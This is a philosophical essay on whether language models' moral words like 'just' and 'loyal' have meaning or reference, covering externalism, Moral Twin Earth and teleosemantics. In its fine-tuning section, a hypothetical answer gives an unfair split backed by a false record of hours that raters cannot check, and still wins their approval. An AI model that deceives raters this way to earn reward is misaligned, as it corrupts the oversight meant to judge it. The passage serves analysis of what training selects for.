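Some psychologists and philosophers think that feelings are part of what abstract words mean. On their view, "loyal" gets some of its meaning from how it feels when a friend stands by you or betrays you. If they are right, the missing emotions in Chlapanis and colleagues' experiment are a part of the words' meaning that the models lack.

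But people may not need the feelings they associate with a word in order to understand it. Xu and colleagues point to studies in which people born with limited or no vision represented colour concepts much as sighted people do. Someone who has never been betrayed could probably learn "loyal" in a similar way. They would not know what betrayal feels like, but it is not obvious that the feeling is part of the word's meaning.

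Being able to make moral judgments is separate from being motivated by them. Philosophers often discuss the *amoralist*, who makes moral judgments but doesn't care about them. For example, a judge who sells verdicts has to work out which verdict would be just to know when a defendant has reason to pay, and may do this better than honest colleagues.

One reply is that the judge uses "just" only in scare quotes, to mean "what other people call just", but this doesn't seem right, because the judge could think that everyone else is wrong about a difficult case. A better reply is that the judge learned the word from people who do care, and that a community in which nobody cared would have no use for it. That may be true, but it requires only that some people in the community care, not that every speaker does.

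A model's indifference to justice, then, would not by itself show that it fails to understand "just". But the judge does care about other things, such as money, so the example doesn't show that a system could understand the word if nothing mattered to it.

Balkenius, Canamero and colleagues argue in *Outline of a sensory-motor perspective on intrinsically moral agents* that a robot's morality should be grounded in internal values that arise from its own body, and should develop as it interacts with its surroundings and with other agents. In their view, moral emotions work much like the other emotions involved in valuing things and making decisions. They hope this could eventually lead to robots that feel guilt and compassion.

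A robot for which a low battery is bad has something to lose when it gives its last charge to a stranded partner, and loyalty seems to require that. But its bodily values only make losing charge bad for the robot. They do not make the gift good, or distinguish a partner who deserves help from one who is exploiting it. Balkenius and colleagues therefore also want robots to learn moral emotions by observing others, and to understand other agents' goals and who is responsible for what. Much of what makes an act loyal or just would still have to come from the robot's dealings with others.

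## Meaning supplied from outside, by designers or by a speech community

People who already knew what "just" and "loyal" mean helped build every moral map described so far. They named the axes, gave the verdicts used to train Guarini's network, or sorted the texts from which researchers computed a loyalty direction. Some philosophers think such help disqualifies a solution to the symbol grounding problem. Others think nearly all speakers get their words' meanings from someone else.

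The strictest ban on outside help is *zero semantic commitment*, a condition that the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi proposed in 2005 after reviewing fifteen years of attempts to solve the problem. Their paper *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* restates the condition in two clauses. The first rules out innatism, so the agent may not start with any meanings installed. The second rules out externalism, so nobody who already understands the symbols may load their meanings in from outside. (In philosophy of language, "externalism" instead means a theory of what fixes the reference of words.) The agent may use its own sensors, motors, computing power and even "educational resources", provided that none of these is already semantic.

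The ban exists because outside help makes the explanation circular. If a machine's state is about loyalty because a person labelled the examples "loyal", we have explained the machine's meaning by taking the person's for granted.

Labelled data, such as Guarini's verdicts, violates the second clause because the labels come from someone who already understands them. Hand-set features violate the first clause, since a designer who gives an agent an "impartiality" axis has supplied a meaning before the agent does anything. People who understood their own words wrote a language model's training text, so it seems to fail the condition too, even though it has no labels. Taddeo and Floridi concluded that all eight strategies they reviewed violated the condition, including Harnad's. They found that the ability to form representations was the hardest to explain without presupposing meaning. Their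 own proposal starts from the internal states an agent enters when it acts.

### Would a child pass?

Vincent Müller argued in 2015 that nothing can meet the condition, including Taddeo and Floridi's own solution. Children seem to fail it too. A child learns "loyal" from adults who say things like "That wasn't very loyal, she asked you to keep it secret." The correction is useful because the adult knows what loyalty is, just as Guarini's verdicts were useful because he knew what permissibility is. Children are also born ready to follow other people's gaze and to treat some things as more alike than others, which may already breach the first clause.

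Taddeo and Floridi could reply that they allow educational resources. But if they accept a parent's corrections, it is hard to see why they should reject a programmer's labels.

The condition makes more sense when applied to a different question, how meaning could first arise. The first speakers had no one to teach them, so a theory of how they came to mean anything can't appeal to teachers. Later speakers can learn from earlier ones without circularity. So a machine that gets its meanings from people may still mean something by its words, even if it doesn't help explain where meaning first came from.

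### How people borrow reference

*Externalism*, in philosophy's usual sense, is the view that what words and thoughts are about depends partly on facts outside the individual's head. Saul Kripke argued for it with examples about names. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) adapt one of them in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* In their version, Luke, a logic student who has never heard of Peano, reads a single sentence saying that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. He texts this to a friend. Luke's message is about Peano, and it is false because the proof was Kurt Gödel's.

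Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel, not Peano. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. On Kripke's account, the name refers to Peano because someone gave it to him and a chain of speakers and writers passed it on to Luke.

Hilary Putnam made a similar point about words for substances. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Even so, "water" referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people used the word for. Putnam also observed that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but their word "elm" still refers to elms because they defer to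 people who can.

Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to thoughts. In his best-known example, a patient believes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. His doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and he accepts the correction. So he had a false belief about arthritis all along. In a community where doctors used "arthritis" for pains in the thigh as well, a man with the same body and personal history would have a different belief, and it could be true.

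Burge's argument doesn't depend on hidden chemistry, so it could apply to "loyal". Suppose a recruit thinks only soldiers can be loyal and says his sister, a nurse, is not. If he accepts correction from other speakers, it is natural to say he was wrong about loyalty rather than right about a private concept.

### Can a language model join the chain?

Mandelkern and Linzen use these examples to answer the argument that a system trained only on form can't refer to anything. A model's inputs are words with a history of use, not bare shapes. If ants happened to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, the pattern would not refer to Peano. Luke's message does, because he belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think we should ask whether a model belongs to such a community, not whether it has had contact with Peano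 or has much information about him.

They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. Over time he learns to send sensible messages, including "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably say that Izzy can refer to things outside the chamber, even though he knows about them only through text.

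Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. They also separate this question from whether the model *itself* refers to anything, as a speaker does. Joining a speech community might require at least an implicit intention to use words as its members do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have such an intention.

Koch tries to close this gap. Kripke had required that someone who picks up a name intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. If I hear "Napoleon" and decide to give that name to my pet aardvark, I have left the chain. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that the intention matters only because it keeps the new use continuous with the old one, and that something else could do the same job. His argument has three steps:

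1. To borrow a name's reference, a user needs some mechanism that ties its own future use to earlier use.
2. After that, the reference stays the same unless the user forms an intention to use the name differently.
3. Training ties a model's use of names to their use in its training text, and a system without intentions can't form a conflicting one.

The second step is plausible for people, since few speakers form an intention about reference each time they say "Obama". The third is more controversial. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial. He objects that models process words as vectors, which people do not appear to do, and that people can use words in ways a model without perception cannot, such as to describe a ball in front of them. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that only the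 continuity matters, whatever mechanism produces it. People who can't recognise Obama, or who can't issue warnings, can still refer to him by name.

This is a good reply, though "continuity" can mean two things. Training makes a model likely to put "Peano" where people would, but Koch needs the model to keep using the word *for Peano*. He can say that it does only if following the pattern is a way of following the practice. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that models are connected to human naming chains. It holds that their outputs can still be true or false, and traces their derivative reference to the intentions behind their design. On that view, meaning comes more from designers than from the speech community.

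Rhee accepts that reference can pass through text but thinks a chain leaves too much unexplained. A chain may connect "Paris" to a city without explaining how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee proposes that expressions refer through *referential profiles*. A profile is a structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings, social uses and habits of correction, which together let speakers converge on the same thing. A person's profile for "loyal" might include a remembered betrayal, the expectation that loyal people keep secrets, and a readiness to withdraw the word when someone points out a lie.

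Models lack the memories and perceptions, but Rhee thinks training can turn the traces that such profiles leave in text into stable patterns of weights and activations. Context then determines which parts of a profile are active. Rhee concludes only that models may have a derivative form of reference that depends on language. Profiles could help explain how a model picks the right Paris, but they can't replace the chain, because Luke's whole profile for "Peano" fits Gödel better.

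### Does meaning need a speaker's intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept much of externalism but deny that it helps language models. Their argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning only if whoever produces it has the right kind of intentions.
2. Language models do not have intentions of that kind.

They conclude that what models produce has no literal meaning at all.

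Their main example for the first premise is the word "bat". Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to mean that, which would make her sentence true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

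They then argue more generally that marks and sounds mean nothing on their own, and that the conventions that give them meaning vary from place to place. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean the luggage space of a car in Britain. When Sita says that there is something in the boot, they think only her intention can settle which conventions apply. The intention need not be conscious. It is enough that a thought containing the relevant concept explains why she spoke.

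The bat example is convincing, but it shows only that intentions can determine which of a word's existing meanings applies. There is no such ambiguity to resolve in "a loyal friend." The argument from conventions is broader, but the history of a use might also determine which conventions apply. When a model trained mostly on English answers an English question, it seems to be continuing the practice of English speakers, whether or not it intends to.

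Hattiangadi and Schoubye also discuss a case that supports borrowing. Sita overhears the sentence about the bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant, and later reports "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." They agree that her report gets its meaning from the first speaker, and that Sita probably doesn't know what she has literally reported. But they insist that she must still defer, and that deferring requires an implicit intention. The question is again whether a mechanism such as training could take the intention's place, as Koch believes.

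Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the second premise by arguing that a model assigns "bat" the same vector whatever it means, so nothing inside the model could determine which meaning it has. This is true only of the initial embedding. In later layers, the vector for "bat" depends on its context, as the vector for "just" does. They also rely on the single vector to object to the proposal that a name refers to the main causal source of the information behind it. On that proposal, they argue, a model might refer to a famous boxer whenever it wrote "Muhammad", even when telling a different Muhammad his credit score. This objection is also weaker because context can change the vector.

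They have other reasons for the second premise. A model learns to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has would be about tokens, not bats. The same design also works on proteins and brain scans, and they see nothing in it that could mark its data as language. In the blog post *Denotation Without Answerability*, anotherpanacea objects that one could tell a similar story about the brain. A description of neurons firing doesn't mention intentions either, yet people have them. This comparison doesn't show that models have intentions, only that describing a system's smallest parts can't rule them out.

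By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own definition, Sita has the relevant intention if her concept of bats, the animals, explains her words. A model's context-sensitive vector for "bat" also helps explain the model's words. To show that the vector is not a concept, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to show that it doesn't represent bats, which is close to what their argument was meant to prove.

Their conclusion is also hard to accept in ordinary cases. A chatbot asked whether any mammals can fly might answer that a bat is a mammal and can fly. They hold that there is no fact about what "bat" means in this answer, and that readers give the answer an *ersatz* meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Readers may learn something true this way. A photocopier preserves an author's meaning by preserving the text, but a model writes new sentences, so it can't preserve meaning as simply.

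Hattiangadi and Schoubye support this contrast with an imaginary language, English\*, that has the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If speakers of English\* produced text with the same statistics as English text, a model trained on it would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that models respond to statistics and not to whether text is intelligible. But an externalist can accept the whole example. People on Earth and Twin Earth also had the same beliefs about water and used the word in the same ways, yet their words referred to different things because their histories differed.

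Their point that few effects represent their causes is harder to answer. Even if loyalty helped to cause the sentences that shaped a model's vector, something more has to make the vector *about* loyalty. For Koch, this is the continuation of a practice. Whether training is enough for that depends on what function it gives the model's states.

### Going around the problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, take a less extreme position. They accept that a model's output can carry information about the world, but argue that the model avoids the grounding problem, rather than solving it, by using text that people had already grounded.

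They compare two routes from a question to a set of claims about the world. Let h be a person's situation, including what they know and want to find out. On the human route, the person consults reliable sources and interprets them, which yields a set of claims P_human(h). On the model's route, the person writes a prompt and interprets the output, which yields P_AI(h). The model's answer is *sound* if

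P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

that is, if every claim in it is also among those the sources support.

Suppose someone asks how Ruth treated Tom during his trial, and the sources support the claims that she visited him and paid for his lawyer. An answer that includes only the visits is sound but incomplete. An answer that also includes the claim that she lied for him in court is unsound, which Floridi and colleagues define as a hallucination. A refusal to answer yields the empty set of claims, which is always sound.

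The human side of their diagram also has an arrow for experience, x: H → W, which runs from people's situations (H) to possible states of the world (W). The model's side has no such arrow. Their argument against grounding then goes roughly as follows:

1. The people who wrote the training text had connected their words to the world through perception, action and the practice of giving reasons.
2. A model handles only what those people produced, and has no experience of the world.
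3. Whatever connection its words have to the world therefore belongs to those people first, and the model has not grounded anything itself.

They sum this up in the phrase "inheritance is not possession".

The first premise is uncontroversial for most words. The second fits a text-only model, but Floridi and colleagues extend it to systems with cameras and robot bodies. They argue that a digital photograph is still a representation and that a robot processes sensor data without human experience. But human brains also work on signals from the eyes and hands, so if handling signals were enough to cut a system off from the world, people would be cut off too. The argument therefore depends on the difference in experience, and Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that it is contentious whether much richer contact through sensors and movement could be enough.

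Their conclusion is closer to Mandelkern and Linzen's than it may seem, because the two sides ask different questions. One asks whether a model's words refer, and the other asks whether the model connected those words to things by itself. Luke didn't connect "Peano" to Peano by himself either, but he learned many other words by seeing and handling things. A text-only model has to borrow all its words, and the philosophers' usual examples of borrowing don't cover that. Izzy, who is confined to a chamber, comes closest, but he has a body, feelings and a strong desire to leave.

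### Moral Twin Earth

These arguments mostly concern names and words like "water". Koch extends his to *paradigm terms*, which apply to whatever is of the same type as some chosen examples, and he includes words for social kinds, such as "money". He doesn't discuss moral words, but we can try extending the approach to them. People might have pointed to some fair verdicts and equal shares and decided that "just" would apply to anything of the same type. Chemical composition determines what counts as the same type for water, but for justice we again face Lokhorst's question to Peterson, "most similar with respect to what?"

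Some philosophers, notably Richard Boyd, have suggested a causal answer to this. On his view, a moral word refers to the property that causally regulates its use, in a way that tends to make people's beliefs about that property more accurate over time. In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised Moral Twin Earth as a counterexample. They imagined two planets where people use moral words for the same purposes, such as deciding what to do and criticising one another. The consequences of actions regulate the use of these words on Earth, while duties that don't depend on consequences regulate it on Moral Twin Earth.

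The word "just" seems to work differently from "water". Suppose that equality regulates "just" on Earth, so people there call a 6–6 split of the two workers' 12 coins just. On Moral Twin Earth, hours worked regulate the word, and people call an 8–4 split just. If "just" worked like "water", it would refer to equal shares on Earth and to shares in proportion to work on Moral Twin Earth. Both groups would then be right, and they would disagree no more than people who call two different liquids "water". But they clearly seem to disagree, since each group thinks the other is dividing the money unjustly.

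If the example works, we can't determine what "just" refers to by tracing the word's causal history. A model could be part of an unbroken chain of users and we still wouldn't know what it refers to by "just". The same would be true of the people who wrote its training text, so this is a problem for externalism about moral words in general, whether people or machines use them.

Ralph Wedgwood replies that a moral term gets its reference from its role in deciding what to do. Roughly, someone who judges that one option is better than another is committed to preferring it, and "better" refers to whatever relation makes preferences of that kind correct. People on both planets give their moral words the same role, so the words refer to the same thing and at least one group is mistaken.

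This explains the disagreement well, but a model that only writes about justice may not give the word this role. An AI agent that divides money according to its verdicts about justice comes closer. A model might also borrow the role, along with the reference, from the people whose text it learned from. "Loyal" fits the account less easily than "better", since someone can agree that an act would be loyal and still reasonably decide against it.

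Other philosophers, including Mark van Roojen, Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, suggest that some moral properties are easier to refer to than others. They draw on David Lewis's idea that words tend to refer to properties that mark real similarities, even when people's use of the words doesn't fit those properties perfectly. If one such property roughly fits both planets' use of "just", both words could refer to it despite the planets' different mistakes. Similarly, a word that a language model learned from confused and conflicting text could still have a definite reference. But this requires a moral property that stands out enough for both words to refer to it. That is a substantial assumption about justice and a larger one about loyalty, which seems to vary more with local customs.

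Horgan and Timmons concluded instead that moral judgments do not get their meaning by describing a property. If they are right, looking for the referent of "just" is the wrong place to start, for people as well as machines. Janice Dowell has questioned the thought experiment itself, arguing that knowing our own language gives us no special insight into what an imaginary community's words mean.

### Whose "just" would a model inherit?

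Real communities disagree about justice too, and a language model learns from many of them at once. Its training text may include writing by people who think justice requires equal shares, people who think it rewards work, and people who associate it mainly with punishment. The use of "loyal" also varies. When a police officer refuses to testify against a colleague, other officers might call the refusal loyal, while a newspaper might call it complicit.

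Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can defer to botanists, but there is no agreed group of experts to settle disputes about justice. Courts have authority over what the law is, but it still makes sense to call a lawful verdict unjust.

Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities, and that this could make the reference of its words quite indeterminate. They add that the same is true of people on a smaller scale. For moral words, how much this matters depends on the answer to Moral Twin Earth. If Wedgwood or Lewis's followers are right, communities that disagree about justice can still be talking about the same thing, and a model can inherit that shared reference from a mixture of them. If instead each community's use fixes what its words refer to, the reference of "just" in a model's output might follow the most common use in the training text, or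 change with the context, as Rhee's profiles for "Paris" do.

The soundness test of Floridi and colleagues gives little guidance here because they allow the human set of claims to contain contradictions, as human sources do. If some sources call the 6–6 split just and others call it unjust, a model can give either answer and pass the test.

Fine-tuning gives one small group extra influence, because developers and the people who rank responses may favour some uses of "just" over others. Koch's argument relies on models using words as they are used in the training text, and fine-tuning can deliberately move models away from that use. This could resemble the aardvark case, in which an old word gets a new reference, or it could resemble persuasion. Someone who comes to think that the 8–4 split is just has changed their mind about justice, not the meaning of the word. We cannot tell which of these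 has happened from a change in which acts a model calls just.

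## Meaning from a history of selection and training

A chain of speakers may pass reference on to a language model, but we still need to know what makes a vector *about* loyalty and not merely one of loyalty's many effects. One answer is *teleosemantics*, the view that a state represents whatever evolution, learning or training selected it to carry information about. Philosophers developed this view for animals, and a standard example is the frog.

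A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark things that move past it. These are usually flies, but frogs also snap at lead pellets. Snapping at a pellet looks like a mistake, and a theory of content should explain why it is one.

### How function makes error possible

The philosopher Fred Dretske started from a relation he called *indication*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, a state R indicates a condition C only if C really obtains and

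P(C | R) = 1,

given normal background conditions. Indication can't be wrong, because nothing indicates what isn't there. It therefore runs into Fodor's disjunction problem: a state that both flies and pellets trigger indicates only "fly or pellet", and the frog never makes a mistake.

Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A thing can have a function and fail to perform it. On the usual account, hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped their owners survive by pumping it, and a heart that has stopped still has this function. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function because the noise didn't help anyone survive. Similarly, the frog's detector exists because it led earlier frogs to food, so its response to a pellet is an error.

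"Error" here means a malfunction, not a moral failing. Defenders of the theory hold that a function alone implies nothing about what anyone ought to do. A model whose state misrepresents a verdict as just would be malfunctioning, but that would not make the model unjust.

Ruth Millikan gave more weight to how a state is used. On her theory, a representation is a message between a producer and a consumer that evolution or learning has designed to cooperate. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash means "danger here and now". It can mean this even if many splashes are false alarms, as long as enough were right to make diving worthwhile. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the system that controls the tongue is the consumer. The tongue system did its job only when there was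 food, so Millikan thinks the state means "frog food here now" rather than "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing".

### Two conditions for a language model

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this approach to language models in the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which appeared in February 2026. They argue that a state has referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it represents, if it meets two conditions:

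1. The state stands in an appropriate causal-informational relation to something in the world.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

The system must also use the information, as the frog does when it strikes.

They consider the first condition the easy one, because human text can give a model an indirect link to the world, much as a single sentence gave Luke a link to Peano. In a 2026 commentary on the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a text-only model depends completely on such links, and call this a substantial difference from the biological case.

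The second condition is harder to meet. A model's immediate task, or *proximate function*, is to predict the next token, and success at this depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look for an *ultimate function*, a task involving the world that the model accomplishes by predicting tokens, such as describing events accurately.

Training may also not count as selection at all. Natural selection favours some organisms over others, while training adjusts the weights of a single network. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Justin Garson's proposal that a process counts as selection if it retains some things rather than others, even if nothing reproduces. Training seems to meet this looser definition, because it strengthens the patterns that reduce error and weakens the rest.

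### Fine-tuning as selection

Their main argument concerns fine-tuning. In a simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and choose whichever is more factually accurate. A method called direct preference optimisation then makes answers like the chosen ones more probable. If y⁺ is the chosen answer, y⁻ the rejected one, π the model in training and π₀ the model before this training, the method reduces

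loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and β controls how far the model may drift from its earlier behaviour. With β = 1, the loss starts at ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes ln 4 and the loss falls to −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22.

Suppose training retains an internal state because it carries information about Tom's trial that helps the model accurately answer who testified. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the state has the function of carrying that information, and it misrepresents the trial if it leads the model to name someone who was not there. The model can still make such mistakes often, because a state can have a function without performing it perfectly.

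Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a relatively marginal procedure and that models are already impressive before it, so it would be odd if it made the difference between having intentionality and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having meaning are separate matters, since a simple animal can have meaningful states and a complex system might produce impressive output without any.

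Moral directions already exist in base models, so fine-tuning can't have created them, but it could still give them a new function. Selection can do the same to an old structure, as when the forelimbs that penguins' ancestors used for flying became flippers for swimming. Similarly, a state that first helped a model predict words could acquire the function of tracking facts if fine-tuning retained it because it tracked them.

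The formula reveals a more serious weakness, because it contains the judges' choice but not the fact that the choice was supposed to reflect. Coelho Mollo and Millière's example assumes that the judges choose according to truth, but in practice judges can reward only what *seems* true to them. This makes little difference for a question about a capital city but may matter a great deal for a question about justice.

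### What prediction alone might select

Coelho Mollo and Millière also make a weaker claim, that pretraining alone may sometimes be enough. The same situation can be described in many ways. If 100 facts can each be phrased in 1,000 ways, a model could memorise 100,000 sentences, or it could track the 100 facts and learn how people phrase them. Tracking the facts takes far less storage, so training may favour states that do this.

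Coelho Mollo and Millière's best example is Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. They did not give it the board or the rules. In Othello, each player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one of their own already on the board, and the trapped discs change sides. A move that traps nothing is illegal.

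Neel Nanda and colleagues later found directions in the network's activations that encoded whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". To test whether the network used this information, they altered the activations so that a disc encoded as "yours" became "mine", without changing the transcript. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. For example, suppose an empty square is next to one of your discs, with one of mine beyond it. I can play on the empty square and trap your disc. If your disc becomes mine, the move no longer traps anything in that row, so the network should stop predicting it unless another row makes it legal.

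This is good evidence that the network tracks the board and relies on it. It is weaker evidence of contact with anything outside the text, because the rules of Othello and the list of moves completely determine the position. "The state of the board" might therefore just be a complicated property of the transcript. Loyalty is different, because no collection of sentences about Ruth guarantees that she is loyal. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that games are a special case, with fixed pieces and strict rules, and expect prediction alone to ground a network's states only in limited domains.

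They make a similar suggestion about learning within a prompt. A prompt might pair colour words with the numbers screens use to display them, then ask for the numbers for "cyan". Success depends on what cyan looks like as well as on which words tend to go together. A similar prompt for "just" would have to include verdicts as examples, and someone would have to supply them.

### Why images and bodies are not enough

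If meaning depends on selection history, training a model on images doesn't by itself give its states meaning. CLIP learns from images and captions by moving the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gives CLIP's states a function beyond matching. A robot body doesn't help either if the language model never learns from what the body does. In the SayCan system, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a robot carries them out, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model.

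On this account, images and a body are therefore not sufficient for grounding. They are not necessary either, because fine-tuning on text can give a model the right kind of history.

Their treatment of CLIP is hard to reconcile with their treatment of Othello-GPT. Recognising dogs helps a network match a photograph to "a dog on a sofa", just as tracking the board helps a network predict moves. If training for efficient prediction can select states that track discs, it isn't clear why training for efficient matching couldn't select states that track dogs.

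The case for grounding is stronger for newer robots. In their 2026 commentary, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss models that learn from perception and movement together, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. Training retains some of these models' states because they help the robot choose actions that achieve a particular result. A robot that misjudges the position of a cup fails to pick it up, regardless of what anyone writes about the attempt. This gives "cup" a more direct connection to the world. Such training does much less to ground "just", because a robot's success in picking up a cup doesn't depend on who owns it.

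### Fairness, approval or wording

Suppose developers fine-tune a model on questions about dividing money, and human raters prefer answers that sound fair. Training strengthens an internal state that is active when the model gives such answers. The state might have been selected for tracking fairness, the raters' approval, or the wording typical of fair answers.

The three could agree throughout training and differ later. In every case below, two workers have done equal work and the model has to divide 12 coins between them.

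| Answer | Fair? | Would raters approve? | Typical wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *In training:* 6 coins each, "because you both deserve equal respect" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *In training:* 12 coins to one worker, "because I say so" | No | No | No |
| *Later:* 6 coins each, in a bare list of payments | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Later:* 8 and 4, with talk of equal respect and a false record of hours that raters can't check | No | Yes | Yes |
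| *Later:* 6 coins each, with talk of equal respect, but raters resent one of the workers | Yes | No | Yes |

If the state responds to fairness, it should be active for the bare list of payments but not for the answer with the false record. If it responds to approval, it should be active for both. If it responds to wording, it should be active only for the answer with the false record. The raters' resentment distinguishes approval from fairness and wording.

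This test would show what triggers the state, but not necessarily what the state represents. As with the "loyal" vector that also responded to flatterers, a state that is active for the answer with the false record might be a mistaken representation of fairness or a correct representation of approval. According to teleosemantics, the history determines which it is, but fairness, approval and wording occurred together throughout that history.

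The same difficulty affects much simpler organisms. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen sediment they need to survive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. Dretske saw two ways to describe this. The magnets have made an error if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured magnets that did both, since the bacteria found the sediment by following the field. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, calls this kind of indeterminacy one of the most prominent objections to naturalistic theories of content. He argues that existing accounts can't solve it, and proposes a version of teleosemantics based on explanation.

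Dretske replied that a creature can represent the more distant condition if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it. A model that learned to recognise fair divisions from lists, stories, court records and arguments would not depend on one kind of wording, so it would be less plausible that the state represents wording. The state could still represent the raters' approval, because every new way of recognising fair divisions would still lead to a reward from them.

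On Millikan's approach, what a state means depends on which condition had to hold for the state to be useful. For the frog, this was the presence of food, because a small dark thing that wasn't food did it no good. For the model, it seems to be the raters' approval. If raters prefer the fairer answer in 95 comparisons out of 100, a state that tracked their approval perfectly would help the model in all 100, while one that tracked fairness perfectly would help in 95 and hurt it in 5. In another common method, a second network learns to predict the raters' choices and its score provides the reward, so that score is another candidate for what the state means.

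Someone who thinks the state means fairness can answer that the raters approved of the 95 answers *because* they were fair, so fairness explains why the state survived and approval was only the means. This reply is strongest if the other five choices were random slips, which a model couldn't learn to track. It is much weaker if the raters shared a bias, which a model could also learn. The reply also assumes that there is a fact about which answers are fair, and in disputed cases the raters' idea of fairness may be the only standard available in training.

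Coelho Mollo and Millière think philosophers have worried too much about this kind of indeterminacy. They regard theories of content as scientific explanations, which don't need to assign every state a single exact content. This is reasonable for the frog, because "frog food" and "small, dark, moving thing" explain most of its behaviour equally well. It is less satisfying for "just", because when fairness and approval conflict, whether the state has anything to do with justice depends on which of them it represents.

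### Swampman

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles an exact duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson. The duplicate, called Swampman, talks as Davidson would, but has no history of evolution or learning. According to teleosemantics, his states have no functions and therefore no content. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which this implication was the most important reason the author's naturalistic colleagues gave for rejecting the theory.

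Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a *Swamp LLM*, a network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model. They accept that its states would represent nothing, since there would be no basis for calling some outputs correct and others mistaken. Even brief fine-tuning could start to give those states content. In a second case, ordinary pretraining happens to produce the same weights as a fine-tuned model. The pretrained model would have whatever content pretraining can provide, but not the content that the fine-tuned model gained from fine-tuning.

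In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor (1998) defends a middle position on which Swampman's states can acquire content. This requires only that something gives the structures behind those states a function and explains why the structures continue to exist. For instance, if Swampman's inner state for food keeps leading him to meals, that success could soon help explain why the state persists.

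The verdict on Swamp LLM is strange but not absurd. Swamp LLM and a trained model with identical weights would give identical answers about Ruth, so knowing their histories wouldn't help us predict what either will do. But history can explain why the trained model has states that keep track of Ruth, whereas in Swamp LLM this is a coincidence. Ordinary copies of a model are not Swamp LLMs, because developers copy the weights of a model that works. The copy has its states because the original's were useful, much as a frog has its detector because its ancestors' detectors were useful.

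### Thermostats and borrowed purposes

A thermostat seems to meet the two conditions too easily. Its metal strip bends as the room warms, so the strip carries information about temperature. The manufacturer chose the strip for that reason, and the thermostat uses the information to control the furnace. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 post, Wojciech Kryszak raises the same problem using the example of a PID controller, a device that keeps a quantity such as temperature steady. Engineers also select its internal states for guiding successful behaviour, and Kryszak asks what the difference is.

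One could accept that the thermostat's strip represents temperature in a very simple way. It can even be wrong, for example when someone puts a candle beside it. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that content brings understanding, so accepting this wouldn't commit them to saying that thermostats understand heat. But meaning would then require much less than most people expect, and showing that a model's states have content would be a smaller achievement.

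One could instead deny that the strip has content of its own, because its function comes from the engineer's purposes. The same objection then applies to language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of *original* intentionality can't rely on functions that depend on other intentional states. Taddeo and Floridi wanted to avoid the same circularity. Functions produced by natural selection avoid it because they don't depend on anyone's purposes, but fine-tuning depends on raters who already understand "fair".

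Cojocariu develops this point by comparing a language model with the frog. A frog whose detector fires at shadows goes hungry, so its success depends on whether there are flies, whereas a language model succeeds when people accept its text. Cojocariu concludes that the model derives its connection to the world from human raters, and that teleosemantics loses its explanatory force when applied to systems selected for how well they use language.

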